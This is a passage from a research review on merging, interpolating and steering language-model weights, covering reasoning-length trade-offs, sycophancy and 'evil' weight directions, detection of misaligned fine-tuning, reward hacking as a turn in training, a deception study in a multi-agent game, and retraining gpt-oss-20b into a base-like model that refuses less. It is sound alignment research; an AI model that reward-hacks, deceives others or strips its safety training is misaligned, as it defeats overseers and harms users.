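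Accuracy can have thresholds too. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) merged the same pairs of Qwen3 models, saw accuracy and length jump between λ = 0.6 and 0.7, and then tested that range in steps of 0.01. In the larger model, most of the gain on AIME 2024 came between 0.60 and 0.63, and on the harder AIME 2025 between 0.61 and 0.65. On HMMT 2025, the hardest of the three competitions, accuracy did not improve significantly until about 0.69.

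One possible reason is that hard problems tend to need long solutions, and errors compound over many steps. If the success rate per step rises from 98% to 99.5%, the chance of getting a 20-step solution right rises from 67% to 90%, but the chance for a 100-step solution rises from 13% to 61%. A smooth improvement in each step can therefore look like a new ability that appears late on hard problems.

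Lan and colleagues propose another explanation, that averaging approximates a checkpoint from a training run that turns the chat model into the reasoning model. A merged model could then beat the Thinking model because it resembles a checkpoint from before training made the reasoning needlessly long. The nearly straight path of RL updates would support this if one parent had been trained from the other. But Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the developers did not make the models this way, so the checkpoint that the average is supposed to approximate may not exist.

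It is surprising that these merges work. Lan and colleagues found that the distance between the two 4-billion-parameter models was 7.9% of the length of the Instruct model's weight vector, compared with about 0.6% in two successful merges from earlier research. The differences were also spread throughout the network. When the researchers used DARE to delete half of them, the model lost nearly all its ability to use language. Simple averaging caused no such collapse at any mixing ratio.

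### The cost in accuracy

Qwen3's success at λ = 0.8 is unusual. In *Outlier Matters*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) put the usual loss from merging at around 10%. They merged Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. On six mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek's version averaged 58.3%, and a merge that weighted the two models equally averaged 52.6%, a relative loss of 10%. Average output fell from 3,817 tokens to 2,167. More elaborate merging methods from earlier work scored between 51.7% and 55.0%.

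The reasoning model in that pair learned by distillation, so the loss does not show how well skills from RL survive merging. It is consistent with the Qwen3 results, where an equal average also did badly. The accuracy lost in a merge can vary widely between benchmarks. At λ = 0.5, the smaller Qwen3 model lost 22% of the Thinking model's accuracy on AIME but only 2% on GPQA.

Zhu and colleagues recovered most of the loss by giving each layer its own coefficient. Reducing λ hurt accuracy most in layers with many unusually large activations (more than five times the average), so they kept a larger share of the reasoning model in those layers. They also scaled down the reasoning model's weights to bring the two models' activations closer together. The best version scored 57.4% with 1,696 tokens per answer. Like the Chimera, it kept more of the reasoning model in the parts that seemed responsible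 for its ability.

Other papers also blend reasoning and chat models. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) sets the merging coefficients by estimating how sensitive each layer is to changes in its weights. *QA-Merging* (2026) adapts the merge to each question. For a pair of Qwen3 models, it shortened responses by 48.5% and kept accuracy higher than the other merging methods did.

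The effect of model size is unclear. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which merging shortened responses by almost half at 7 billion parameters with no loss of accuracy, but worked less well at 1.5 billion and at 14 to 32 billion. The Chimera shows that large size alone does not prevent a good result.

The result also depends on which model is merged with the Thinking model. Wu and colleagues repeated the λ = 0.8 merge with the pretrained base model in place of the Instruct model. Average accuracy on AIME dropped from 80.5% to 67.7%, while pass@64 stayed at 93.3%. By their measure, the base model's weights are more than twice as far from the Thinking model's as the Instruct model's are, so the same λ makes a larger change. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to undo RL, because merging with the base model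 goes back furthest in training, and so might do most to restore earlier dispositions, but it also made the model much less reliable.

### Longer reasoning and persistent action

Merges with a coding agent show that longer thinking does not always make a model pursue its goals more persistently. In *M2A*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an agent from Qwen3-8B-Base on 30,000 examples of coding work, then merged it with a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They tested on SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix real software problems by reading files, editing them and running programs.

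| Model | Problems solved | Reasoning tokens per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 44.0% | 253 | 175 |
| Reasoning model | 0.2% | 1,801 | 9 |
| Plain merge | 47.6% | 837 | 87 |
| Selective merge (M2A) | 51.2% | 327 | 178 |

The reasoning model thought at great length and hardly acted. Adding its weight difference to the agent's weights more than tripled the reasoning at each step and halved the number of steps. Neither figure measures goal-directed behaviour by itself. This plain merge solved slightly more problems than the original agent, so the fewer steps do not mean that it gave up more easily.

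The selective merge removes the parts of the reasoning model's weight difference that would interfere with acting. The researchers recorded the agent's activations around the moments when it starts or stops thinking and when it calls a tool. In each layer, they collected the directions of these activations in a matrix Q, with perpendicular columns of length 1, and changed the weight difference ΔW to

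ΔW(I − QQᵀ).

For any activation h that is a combination of those directions, QQᵀh = h, so the new weight difference maps h to zero. The merge therefore doesn't change the layer's response to h, but it can change the response to other activations. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also adjusted the coefficient in each layer and skipped layers where the two models' changes pointed in less similar directions. Without the projection, most of the improvement disappeared.

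This suggests that researchers can sometimes merge in one behaviour while protecting another. To remove goal-directed behaviour in a similar way, they would have to know which activations underlie it. An agent's tool calls are easy to find because special markers surround them, but a persistent goal has no such markers.

### What reasoning training amplifies

Merging changes how much of a reasoning model's training carries over, so it helps to know what that training adds besides longer responses. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with chat or base models, mostly from the same families. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 open models on six benchmarks and had GPT-4o record which of nine behaviours appeared in each response. The table gives the rates for three of these behaviours, first for the reasoning models and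 then for the others.

| Benchmark | Self-correction | Planning | Goal tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 55% / 13% | 91% / 92% | 80% / 82% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45% / 7% | 87% / 84% | 72% / 76% |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 22% / 3% | 74% / 50% | 68% / 50% |
| VisualPuzzles | 51% / 15% | 63% / 67% | 40% / 52% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 55% / 4% | 64% / 39% | 63% / 38% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 49% / 5% | 75% / 40% | 65% / 36% |

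On every benchmark, the reasoning models corrected themselves, considered alternatives (a form of search) and expressed doubt far more often than their chat versions. Longer responses give these behaviours more chances to appear, but in the text-only models the differences remained among responses of similar length, except the shortest.

Nyandwi and colleagues describe planning and goal tracking as largely unchanged, which is accurate for MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, but both were much more common in the reasoning models on LogiQA2, MathVista and MMMU. Goal tracking here covers only remarks about what the model has established so far and what remains to be solved. A model can make such remarks on a mathematics problem without tending to work around obstacles in the world. The labels come from visible text, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and AI judges agreed less on some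 behaviours that concern how a response is organised.

Recovery from mistakes is a closer measure of persistence. On MATH-500, when the judge detected a flaw in the reasoning, reasoning models still reached the right answer 41% of the time, compared with 18% for the other models. On LogiQA2, reasoning models recovered less often than the others, 11% of the time compared with 25%, so reasoning training does not make models better at recovering in general.

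RL may not be the main source of these habits either. Nyandwi and colleagues also tested two Olmo 3 checkpoints from before DPO and RLVR. The Think checkpoint, trained on other models' solutions, corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, compared with 1.0% for the Instruct checkpoint. Averaging the final Think model with the earlier one could undo much of the RL but leave self-correction largely in place, because both models may correct themselves often.

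## Changing a single trait by adding or subtracting weights

Averaging shrinks the whole weight difference between two models, including the changes worth keeping. Some researchers have instead tried to isolate the weight changes behind one trait, so they can adjust it without changing the rest of the model. The approach goes back to *Editing models with task arithmetic*, in which researchers subtracted a model's pretrained weights from its fine-tuned weights, then added or subtracted the difference to change a model's behaviour. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (ICLR 2026) extends this to traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right.

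### How contrastive weight steering works

The researchers start with a model θ_0 and a set of simple questions. The model answers the questions under instructions to show the trait, and again under instructions to show its opposite. They then delete the instructions and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, usually with low-rank adapters, so that each copy learns to behave that way unprompted. Subtracting the weights of one copy from those of the other gives a direction for the trait:

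w = θ_+ − θ_−.

Adding a multiple of it to a model's weights changes the trait:

θ_steered = θ + kw.

A positive k strengthens the trait and a negative k weakens it. The model θ can be the original or a version since fine-tuned for another purpose.

The second copy is there to cancel side effects. Fine-tuning on any set of answers also teaches a model their length, format and subject matter. If both copies learn the same incidental change c, while the trait moves one copy by t and the other by −t, then

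w = (θ_0 + c + t) − (θ_0 + c − t) = 2t.

The cancellation depends on how closely the two sets of answers match in everything but sycophancy. If the sycophantic answers are also longer, w will include a push toward longer answers.

The method assumes that the effects of small weight changes roughly add up, which is the researchers' explanation for why it works. This assumption is also a reason to expect problems when k is large.

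### Results on sycophancy, unethical choices and refusals

The main alternative is activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers compared their method with a version that uses persona vectors, each calculated as the difference between the model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it does not.

The test questions for sycophancy differed more from the training examples than those in earlier studies did. Activation steering had surprisingly little effect on the model's answers to them. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone.

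In a small test of a learned shortcut, they also fine-tuned a model on greatest-common-divisor problems where the user's suggested answer was always right, then tested it on problems where the suggestion was always wrong. Subtracting the sycophancy direction again worked better than activation steering. In general, weight steering could reduce sycophancy learned in fine-tuning while preserving the model's gains on the task. This is close to what someone reversing RL would want, but the training here was supervised and the shortcut was simple.

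To induce misalignment, the researchers added a direction for "evil" behaviour to the models' weights. The effect carried over to multiple-choice questions about whether to act ethically, and did so better than the effect of activation steering. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the results depended heavily on the exact format, and activation steering more often produced reasoning that didn't match the final answer.

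In another experiment, they taught a model never to refuse school mathematics questions and then asked it harmful questions in the same style. A weight direction built from a few blatantly harmful requests restored refusals, while activation steering based on the same requests failed. Mixing refusals into the original fine-tuning also worked surprisingly well, so a developer who anticipates the problem may not need weight steering.

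Strong steering of either kind damages general ability. Weight steering often changed behaviour more before this damage appeared, but the researchers measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. A model could pass those tests and still have become worse at long tasks.

The comparison also covers only one kind of activation steering. Other kinds have since worked well against reward hacking, which means earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the intended task. In *Breaking Bad* (2026), subtracting a vector associated with a task going badly lowered the rate of reward hacking from 97% to 39%. A random vector had no effect, though one for nostalgia lowered the rate to 83%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) reports significant reductions in tasks with tool calls and long contexts,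 with little loss of capability.

Activation vectors may remain usable after RL. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared the directions for three concepts in a model before and after RL, with and without an opportunity to hack the reward. The cosine similarity was at least 0.99 in every case.

### Detecting misaligned fine-tuning from the weights

A weight direction can also serve as a detector. Let τ be the change in a model's weights during some new fine-tuning. Its cosine similarity to the "evil" direction is

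cos(τ, w_evil) = (τ · w_evil) / (‖τ‖ ‖w_evil‖).

The researchers computed this similarity for models trained on data known to cause emergent misalignment and for models trained on harmless data. Apart from a few odd cases, it showed which models were trained on the harmful data. The method does not require a prompt that makes the model misbehave, so it might catch behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

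The researchers doubt that the method would catch every kind of misalignment. They built the direction from behaviour that people recognise as bad, so it may detect only that kind. Subtracting the direction could likewise remove the recognisable misalignment and leave something subtler in place. They hope that directions learned from obvious cases will also work on subtle ones, but do not know how well. The method would also miss misalignment that a model arrives at by reasoning during a task, if training had not built the tendency into its weights. The researchers expect most serious misalignment to leave some trace in the weights until AI systems become far more capable than people.

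Reward-seeking could be hard for such a detector to catch. A model that works out what its grader rewards may behave helpfully most of the time, and the weight changes that produce this behavior may not resemble those of a model trained to sound malicious.

Detection may also depend on how researchers construct the direction. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. After training with low-rank adapters, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. By one measure, the adapters moved the instruction-tuned model's activations toward a misalignment direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away. By a second, independently built measure, both methods moved the activations away, full fine-tuning more so. Using the second measure,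 a detector that flagged any positive similarity to the misalignment direction would have missed the model trained with adapters. The study measured activations, but a detector based on weights could have a similar problem.

*Watch the Weights* describes a way to monitor models without examples of a particular trait. The method examines the leading singular vectors, which are the main directions of change in the weights, so it does not require guessing what the fine-tuning data contained. It may therefore be useful for detecting hidden behaviours that nobody has thought to describe.

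### What happens when everything shrinks together

Averaging can also remove unwanted behaviour without anyone identifying its direction. Pandey, in *Cheap Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with a low-rank adapter on text that included 100 planted 16-digit strings, then averaged the fine-tuned model with its base model. At λ = 1, 97% of the strings could be extracted, compared with none at λ = 0.5. The average loss on new text, a measure of prediction error, fell from 2.39 to 2.20.

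However, the loss of 2.20 only matched the base model's. By this measure, fine-tuning had made the model worse, so averaging had no useful skill to remove. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether averaging can separate an unwanted change from a valuable one. The comparison with early stopping is more informative. At a loss of about 2.25, the averaged model revealed 7% of the strings, while an early checkpoint revealed 71%. Averaging therefore did much more here than return the model to an earlier point in training.

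The disappearance of the strings may also overstate how much the model forgot. Suppose extraction requires all 16 digits to be correct. If the model gets each digit right 99.8% of the time, it reproduces a string 97% of the time. If averaging lowered the rate per digit to 75%, the model would reproduce a string only 1% of the time, although it would still predict each digit far better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time.

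Averaging can also restore a disposition that training has weakened. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on four harmless tasks. It then averaged each fine-tuned model with the original, choosing λ by performance on the task. The table shows how often the models complied with the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI.

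| Fine-tuning task | Original | Fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Reasoning | 1.2% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Programming | 1.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Tool use | 1.2% | 3.5% | 2.4% |

Merging reversed about 92% of the damage from medical training but only 45% of the damage from tool-use training. The merged models did their tasks at least as well as the fine-tuned ones. On medical advice, a λ of about 0.5 to 0.6 gave the best balance.

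The safety in these merges came from the earlier model, so averaging with a pretrained base model, which has had no safety training, would probably not restore it. An earlier study, *Fuse to Forget* (2023), found the same principle in models that had learned misleading shortcuts. Merging preserved the ability that the models shared but removed shortcuts that only one of them had learned.

Merging can weaken a model's general skills. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes merging three post-trained models with their base models. Even a small share of the base model lowered performance in two of them, severely in one. The third improved slightly overall but lost some of its earlier knowledge.

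### Why a merged model can look safer than it is

Misaligned behaviours can fade at different rates, just like the skills that Ren and colleagues merged. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied low-rank adapters that had learned to give bad medical or financial advice and had also become misaligned on unrelated questions. They mixed these with other adapters. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained as λ, the misaligned adapter's share of the mix, decreased. Where the other adapter was also misaligned, the percentages are relative to the weighted average of the two adapters' misalignment rates.

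| λ | Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless partner | Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 78% | 77% | 89% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 45% | 91% | 86% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 19% | 83% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 5% | 96% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1% | 95% | 92% |

When a misaligned adapter was combined with a harmless one, broad misalignment almost disappeared at λ = 0.5. It hardly decreased when both adapters were misaligned, even though one was trained on medical advice and the other on financial advice. Averaging two checkpoints from the same RL run could fail for the same reason if both already had the unwanted disposition.

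The narrow behaviour that the adapters had learned directly was more durable than the broad misalignment. At λ = 0.6, the Qwen model kept 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice but only 10% of its broad misalignment. Across four adapters and seven mixtures, the narrow behaviour was significantly more durable in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly less durable in none. Testing a merged model only for broad misalignment could therefore miss the remaining harm.

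Zhou and Rodolà traced the difference to redundancy. When they deleted random entries from an adapter without adding a partner, the narrow behaviour again survived better than the broad misalignment. With 60% of the entries left, the Qwen model kept roughly 30% of the narrow behaviour and never more than about 10% of the broad misalignment. Interference from the partner therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

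The λ needed to remove a disposition also varies with how the model acquired it. When a random adapter made up a quarter of the mixture, the Qwen model kept 38% of the broad misalignment caused by medical training but 87% of the broad misalignment caused by financial training.

These adapters came from supervised training, and merging all of a model's weights could work differently. If the pattern holds for RL, the tendencies that the reward directly encourages may last longest. The selfishness that Jiao and colleagues saw spread from one game to unrelated tasks might fade early, while the tendency to exploit a grader might persist along with the trained skill.

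### Reward hacking as a turn in the path of training

Subtracting a direction would work better than averaging if reward hacking moved the weights in a different direction from the rest of training. Deng, Huang and colleagues found some evidence that it does in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RL on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole, and compared this run with one in which the model did not learn to hack.

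For each weight matrix, they compared the main direction of change by step 20 with the main direction by step 80. In the clean run, the average similarity between the two was about 0.8 in nearly all parts of the network. In the hacking run, it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. Ordinary RL reached a high rate of hacking within about 50 steps, so the direction changed over roughly the period in which the model learned the shortcut.

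They then tried to keep training on the clean path. A short period of supervised training on clean data gave K main directions for each weight matrix. During RL, they replaced each gradient G with

G' = UΛUᵀG,

where the columns of U are the clean directions and Λ gives the more important ones greater weight. This discards the parts of the update that would change a layer's output in other directions. The table shows the true reward, measured on problems without the loophole.

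| Method | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The projected runs reached slightly higher peaks of true reward than ordinary RL, so slower learning in general cannot easily explain the delay in hacking. But the method prevents reward hacking during training, and was not tested as a way to remove it afterwards.

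The result also shows when averaging would be a poor choice. Suppose training first adds useful progress p to the weights and then a separate change h as the model learns to hack:

θ_final = θ_0 + p + h.

Averaging at λ = 0.5 keeps half of p and half of h. Stopping training before the turn keeps all of p and none of h, and subtracting h would do the same if someone could measure it. Deng and colleagues' ordinary RL run is consistent with this, since its true reward peaked at 0.505 before collapsing.

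Blocking a direction in the weights does not always stop a model from learning a trait. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) prevented two kinds of weight matrix from learning along a set of misalignment directions. Broad misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Removing the same directions from the activations throughout training eliminated broad misalignment. The weight restriction may have failed because later layers can turn permitted changes into activations along the blocked directions.

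When Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-32B's activations away from the misalignment direction during training on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%. In a 7-billion-parameter version, the share rose from about 24% to 50%. Steering with random directions caused no such increase.

### Measuring reward hacking between two sets of weights

The most direct test of how reward hacking changes with interpolation comes from Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to solve programming problems, using a family of rewards:

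R_k(y) = 1 if program y passes every test with an input shorter than 10^k characters, and 0 otherwise.

With a low k, a program can earn full reward even if it would run out of time on larger inputs. The strictest reward used every test. All models in a family started from the same supervised checkpoint, and the final evaluation used the full set of tests for every model. When the 32-billion-parameter models worked as coding agents, 139 programs ran out of time or memory after training with the loosest reward, compared with 69 after training with the strictest.

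Zheng and colleagues then interpolated between a loosely trained and a strictly trained model. As the strict model's share rose from 0 to 1, time and memory failures on hard problems fell smoothly. Wrong answers and crashes rose by a similar amount, so the solve rate stayed nearly flat. The same trade-off appeared in single-turn reasoning, tool use and agentic coding.

They could also go beyond the strict model by subtracting more of the difference between the two:

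θ = θ_strict − β(θ_loose − θ_strict).

This method is contrastive weight steering with two RL runs instead of two supervised copies. On 141 problems that both models solved, the β = 1 model's correct programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's. When β was too large, the model gave badly formatted answers, often because it ran out of tokens.

Writing slow programs is a mild form of reward hacking, and a model may do it because it cannot find a faster method. The rise in wrong answers fits that explanation, since the strict models seem to have attempted harder algorithms and failed more often. Both of the interpolated models had been through RL, so the experiment shows how to move between two rewards, but it doesn't show how to return to a model's behaviour before RL.

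Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found less encouraging evidence in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They put a model with 410 million parameters through four rounds of RLHF, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The small model tended to exploit flaws in the reward model that trained it. Before each new round, they either returned to the original supervised model, continued from the latest one, or interpolated between the latest weights and those from the start of the round just finished. Returning to the original was reliable but limited further improvement. With the other two methods, the model often failed to recover from early exploitation. More RL followed each interpolation, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of averaging.

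A search of recent preprints found no study that measured deception, power-seeking or resistance to shutdown at intermediate values of λ. It also found none that measured how reward hacking changes as an RL-trained model's weights are interpolated back to their values before RL.

*Four Bridges* (2026) shows how such an experiment could work for deception. In a game with several agents, a model could warn another agent about a deadly room or steer it inside. The researchers tested four strengths of activation steering, and the model was deceptive in 67%, 35%, 4% and 0% of runs, from the weakest to the strongest. At the two intermediate strengths, another 24% and 29% of runs were mixed. In many of these, the model steered an agent toward the room before disclosing the danger. An experiment with averaged weights would also need to record runs in which the model starts to deceive someone and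 then changes course.

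## Retraining gpt-oss-20b to continue web text

Averaging requires an earlier checkpoint, which developers do not always publish. In August 2025, OpenAI released the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b without its base model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the training as a mix of RL and techniques informed by o3 and other internal models. Less than two weeks after the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, released a version he had retrained on ordinary web pages to make it behave like a base model again.

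### A small change to three layers

VentureBeat (2025) reports that Morris first tried to get the same behaviour with clever prompts, but this did not work. After talking to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, he tried another approach. If post-training had left most of the pretrained knowledge in the weights, a small change to them might be enough to make the model predict text again.

He made this change with a low-rank adapter, which replaces a weight matrix W with

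W' = W + AB.

If W has d rows and k columns, A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. Training adjusts only A and B, which together contain r(d + k) numbers. For a 3,000-by-3,000 matrix and a rank r of 16, that means training 96,000 numbers instead of 9 million.

According to the Hugging Face model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, Morris applied rank-16 adapters to the feed-forward blocks of layers 7, 15 and 23, out of the 24 that OpenAI lists. The adapters had about 60 million parameters, or 0.3% of the model's 21 billion. He trained them for 1,500 steps on batches of 16 samples from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The total of 24,000 samples roughly matches the 20,000 documents that VentureBeat reports. Training took four days on eight GPUs.

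Each sample was limited to 8,192 tokens, so the training text came to at most 197 million tokens, compared with the 6 trillion in Olmo 3's pretraining. This is too little to teach a model much about the world, so nearly all of the model's knowledge must have come from OpenAI's training. When Morris tested the retrained model on six book excerpts, it reproduced three word for word.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* supports the assumption that pretrained knowledge mostly survives. The study compares nearly 30 models with their earlier checkpoints, question by question. It counts the questions that a model got right before a stage of training and wrong after it, then subtracts the share that lucky guesses would explain. For questions with k options, that share is

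F_chance = (1 − a_pre) / (k − 1) · (1 − a_post),

where a_pre and a_post are the accuracies before and after training. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and no wrong answers become right. The model has lost 10% of the questions, and guessing explains 2 percentage points of that, which leaves 8%. (The paper gives about 6%, which does not follow from its formula.)

For base models that went through instruction tuning or reasoning training, forgetting was mostly below 20%, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Supervised training and RL had similar effects. Some of the measured losses may be scoring errors. For example, some models trained on code put their answers inside a program, where automatic scoring could miss them.

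### How the model treats plain text

The retrained model continues a text instead of answering it. Given "What is the capital of France?", it wrote more quiz questions, such as who the president of Peru is and how many ounces are in a pound. It treated "Why is the sky blue?" as the opening of a popular science article. After the first line of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", it continued almost correctly to the end of the first verse and then made up its own lines.

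The retrained model also stopped reasoning step by step by default, and it refused less. VentureBeat reports that it would list profanity or give instructions for building a weapon, both of which the original would refuse. These observations come from short tests, and neither VentureBeat nor the model card gives a refusal rate for either version.

### The old behaviour under the old prompt format

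The retrained model could still act as an assistant when prompted to. In a dialogue with turns labelled "Human" and "Assistant", it sometimes behaved like a polite chatbot. With gpt-oss's original chat template, it could still carry out reasoning tasks. Morris expected it to perform somewhat worse, but the model card includes no measurements.

The chatbot behaviour is weak evidence that the effects of post-training survived. The web contains many dialogues between people and assistants, so a model that had never been post-trained might also continue one politely. The chat template result is stronger evidence, because the template uses special markers that web pages do not normally contain. A model's ability to reason in response to those markers almost certainly comes from post-training.

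Morris's model therefore clearly fails one of the four tests of removal, the one that uses prompts resembling the original training. The experimenter does not need to measure how quickly the model relearns to reason, because it can still reason without further training. Harmful behaviour that depended on the prompt in this way would be conditional misalignment.

One plausible explanation is that retraining changed the model's default guess about what kind of text it is in. Suppose the model treats every prompt as either a chat or a web page. By Bayes' rule,

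odds of a chat = default odds × evidence from the format.

The table shows what would happen if post-training had set the default odds at 99 to 1 in favour of a chat and retraining had reversed them. The numbers are illustrative.

| Prompt format | Evidence for a chat | Chance of a chat before retraining | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1 | 99% | 1% |
| Labelled dialogue | 100 | 99.99% | 50% |
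| Original chat template | 10,000 | over 99.99% | 99% |

This would explain all three observations, including the model's inconsistent behaviour in labelled dialogues. It would also mean that retraining had left the assistant's habits largely intact and changed only when the model uses them. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* cites an earlier study by Kotha and colleagues that similarly concluded that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers it should do, without erasing its abilities.

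This outcome is likely because none of Morris's training samples used the chat template, so the loss never penalised the model for reasoning after the template. For the same reason, text meant to remove a disposition from a coding agent would have to include tool calls and test results, along with examples of what the model should do instead.

### Recovering outputs and recovering weights

After criticism online, Morris clarified that he had not recovered the base model's weights. He said he had recovered its distribution, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible continuations, "with some error".

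Different weights can produce the same outputs. A tiny network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 does the same thing as one that multiplies by 3 and then by 2. In a large network there are far more such possibilities. If δ is the change that OpenAI's post-training made to the weights, then

θ_base = θ_post − δ, while θ_retrained = θ_post + AB.

These are equal only if AB = −δ. Morris changed parts of three layers, and OpenAI's training almost certainly changed other layers too, so his adapter cannot have reversed δ. The retrained weights therefore cannot replace the original base weights in methods that need a weight difference, such as task arithmetic.

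The claim about the distribution is also hard to check. The natural measure would be the KL divergence between the retrained model and the original base model, but only OpenAI has the base model. Training on FineWeb pushes the model toward FineWeb's mixture of text, which may differ from OpenAI's pretraining data. Even a close match on web pages would not guarantee a match on other prompts. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to try the method on instruction-tuned models such as Qwen's, which would allow a direct comparison because many Qwen base models are public.

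Neither VentureBeat nor the model card reports measurements of calibration, output diversity or behaviour as an agent. CodeSOTA's *gpt-oss-20b-base* lists later scores on Polish-language tasks, with an average of 48.9%, but these do not measure any of the three. Calibration might well have improved on plain text, because next-token training penalises overconfidence, as Nakkiran and colleagues explain. There is less reason to expect this under the chat template. Goal-directed behaviour would be easy to test, since Arghal and colleagues have already studied the original gpt-oss-20b on a grid with keys and locked doors. Running the same tasks on Morris's version with the chat template would show whether it still plans around obstacles.

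### How small a change post-training makes

Morris's approach draws on the argument that post-training adds little to what a model learned in pretraining. Some of the strongest evidence comes from experiments that restrict how much RL can change. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used 100 problems to train an adapter, with 0.27 to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model, to imitate the model's RL-trained version. With the adapter, the base model matched the RL-trained version's accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, for all four pairs of models tested.

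Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their adapter changes a weight matrix W to

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which several matrices can share. With 13 such numbers in total, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised training with 13 numbers reached only 83%.

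The jump on GSM8K may overstate how much the model learned. In another table in the same paper, the untrained model already scores 88.2% on this benchmark, so part of the gain could come from learning the expected answer format. The results across six mathematics benchmarks are more convincing, with training 196 parameters achieving 87% of the average improvement from training all 7.6 billion. For Qwen2.5-7B-Math, the same number of parameters achieved only 29%.

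Morris and colleagues attribute the difference between RL and supervised training to how much information each provides. If a model attempts a problem four times and learns only whether each attempt was right, it receives at most 4 bits of information. Three passes through GSM8K's 7,500 training problems would then provide at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. In supervised training, the model learns to predict every token, including details unrelated to the task. A 1,000-token web page could easily contain 3,000 bits. If this is right, much of Morris's 60-million-parameter adapter for gpt-oss-20b may serve to match the style of web pages, and a change that only undid OpenAI's RL could be far smaller.

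But a change that takes little space to write down can have large effects. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given level of performance. After pretraining alone, strong performance is often possible but can require a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte is enough. The study presents this as support for the view that abilities come from pretraining, but it also shows that post-training makes those abilities far easier to use. For a disposition, how easily it is brought out may matter most, since a base model that could scheme if given a long enough prompt is much less worrying than one that schemes by default.

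### Why fine-tuned behaviour is easy to reverse

Jain, Kirk and colleagues had already used Morris's basic method on much smaller models. They called it reverse fine-tuning in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). They fine-tuned a pretrained model on a new task, then trained it again on data like its pretraining data to see how quickly its old abilities returned.

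In one experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model to count how often certain letters appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using strings that always contained one more b than a. The model could succeed by counting a, which it had already learned to do, and adding one. The researchers call a simple adjustment like this a wrapper. If f is the original ability, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a.

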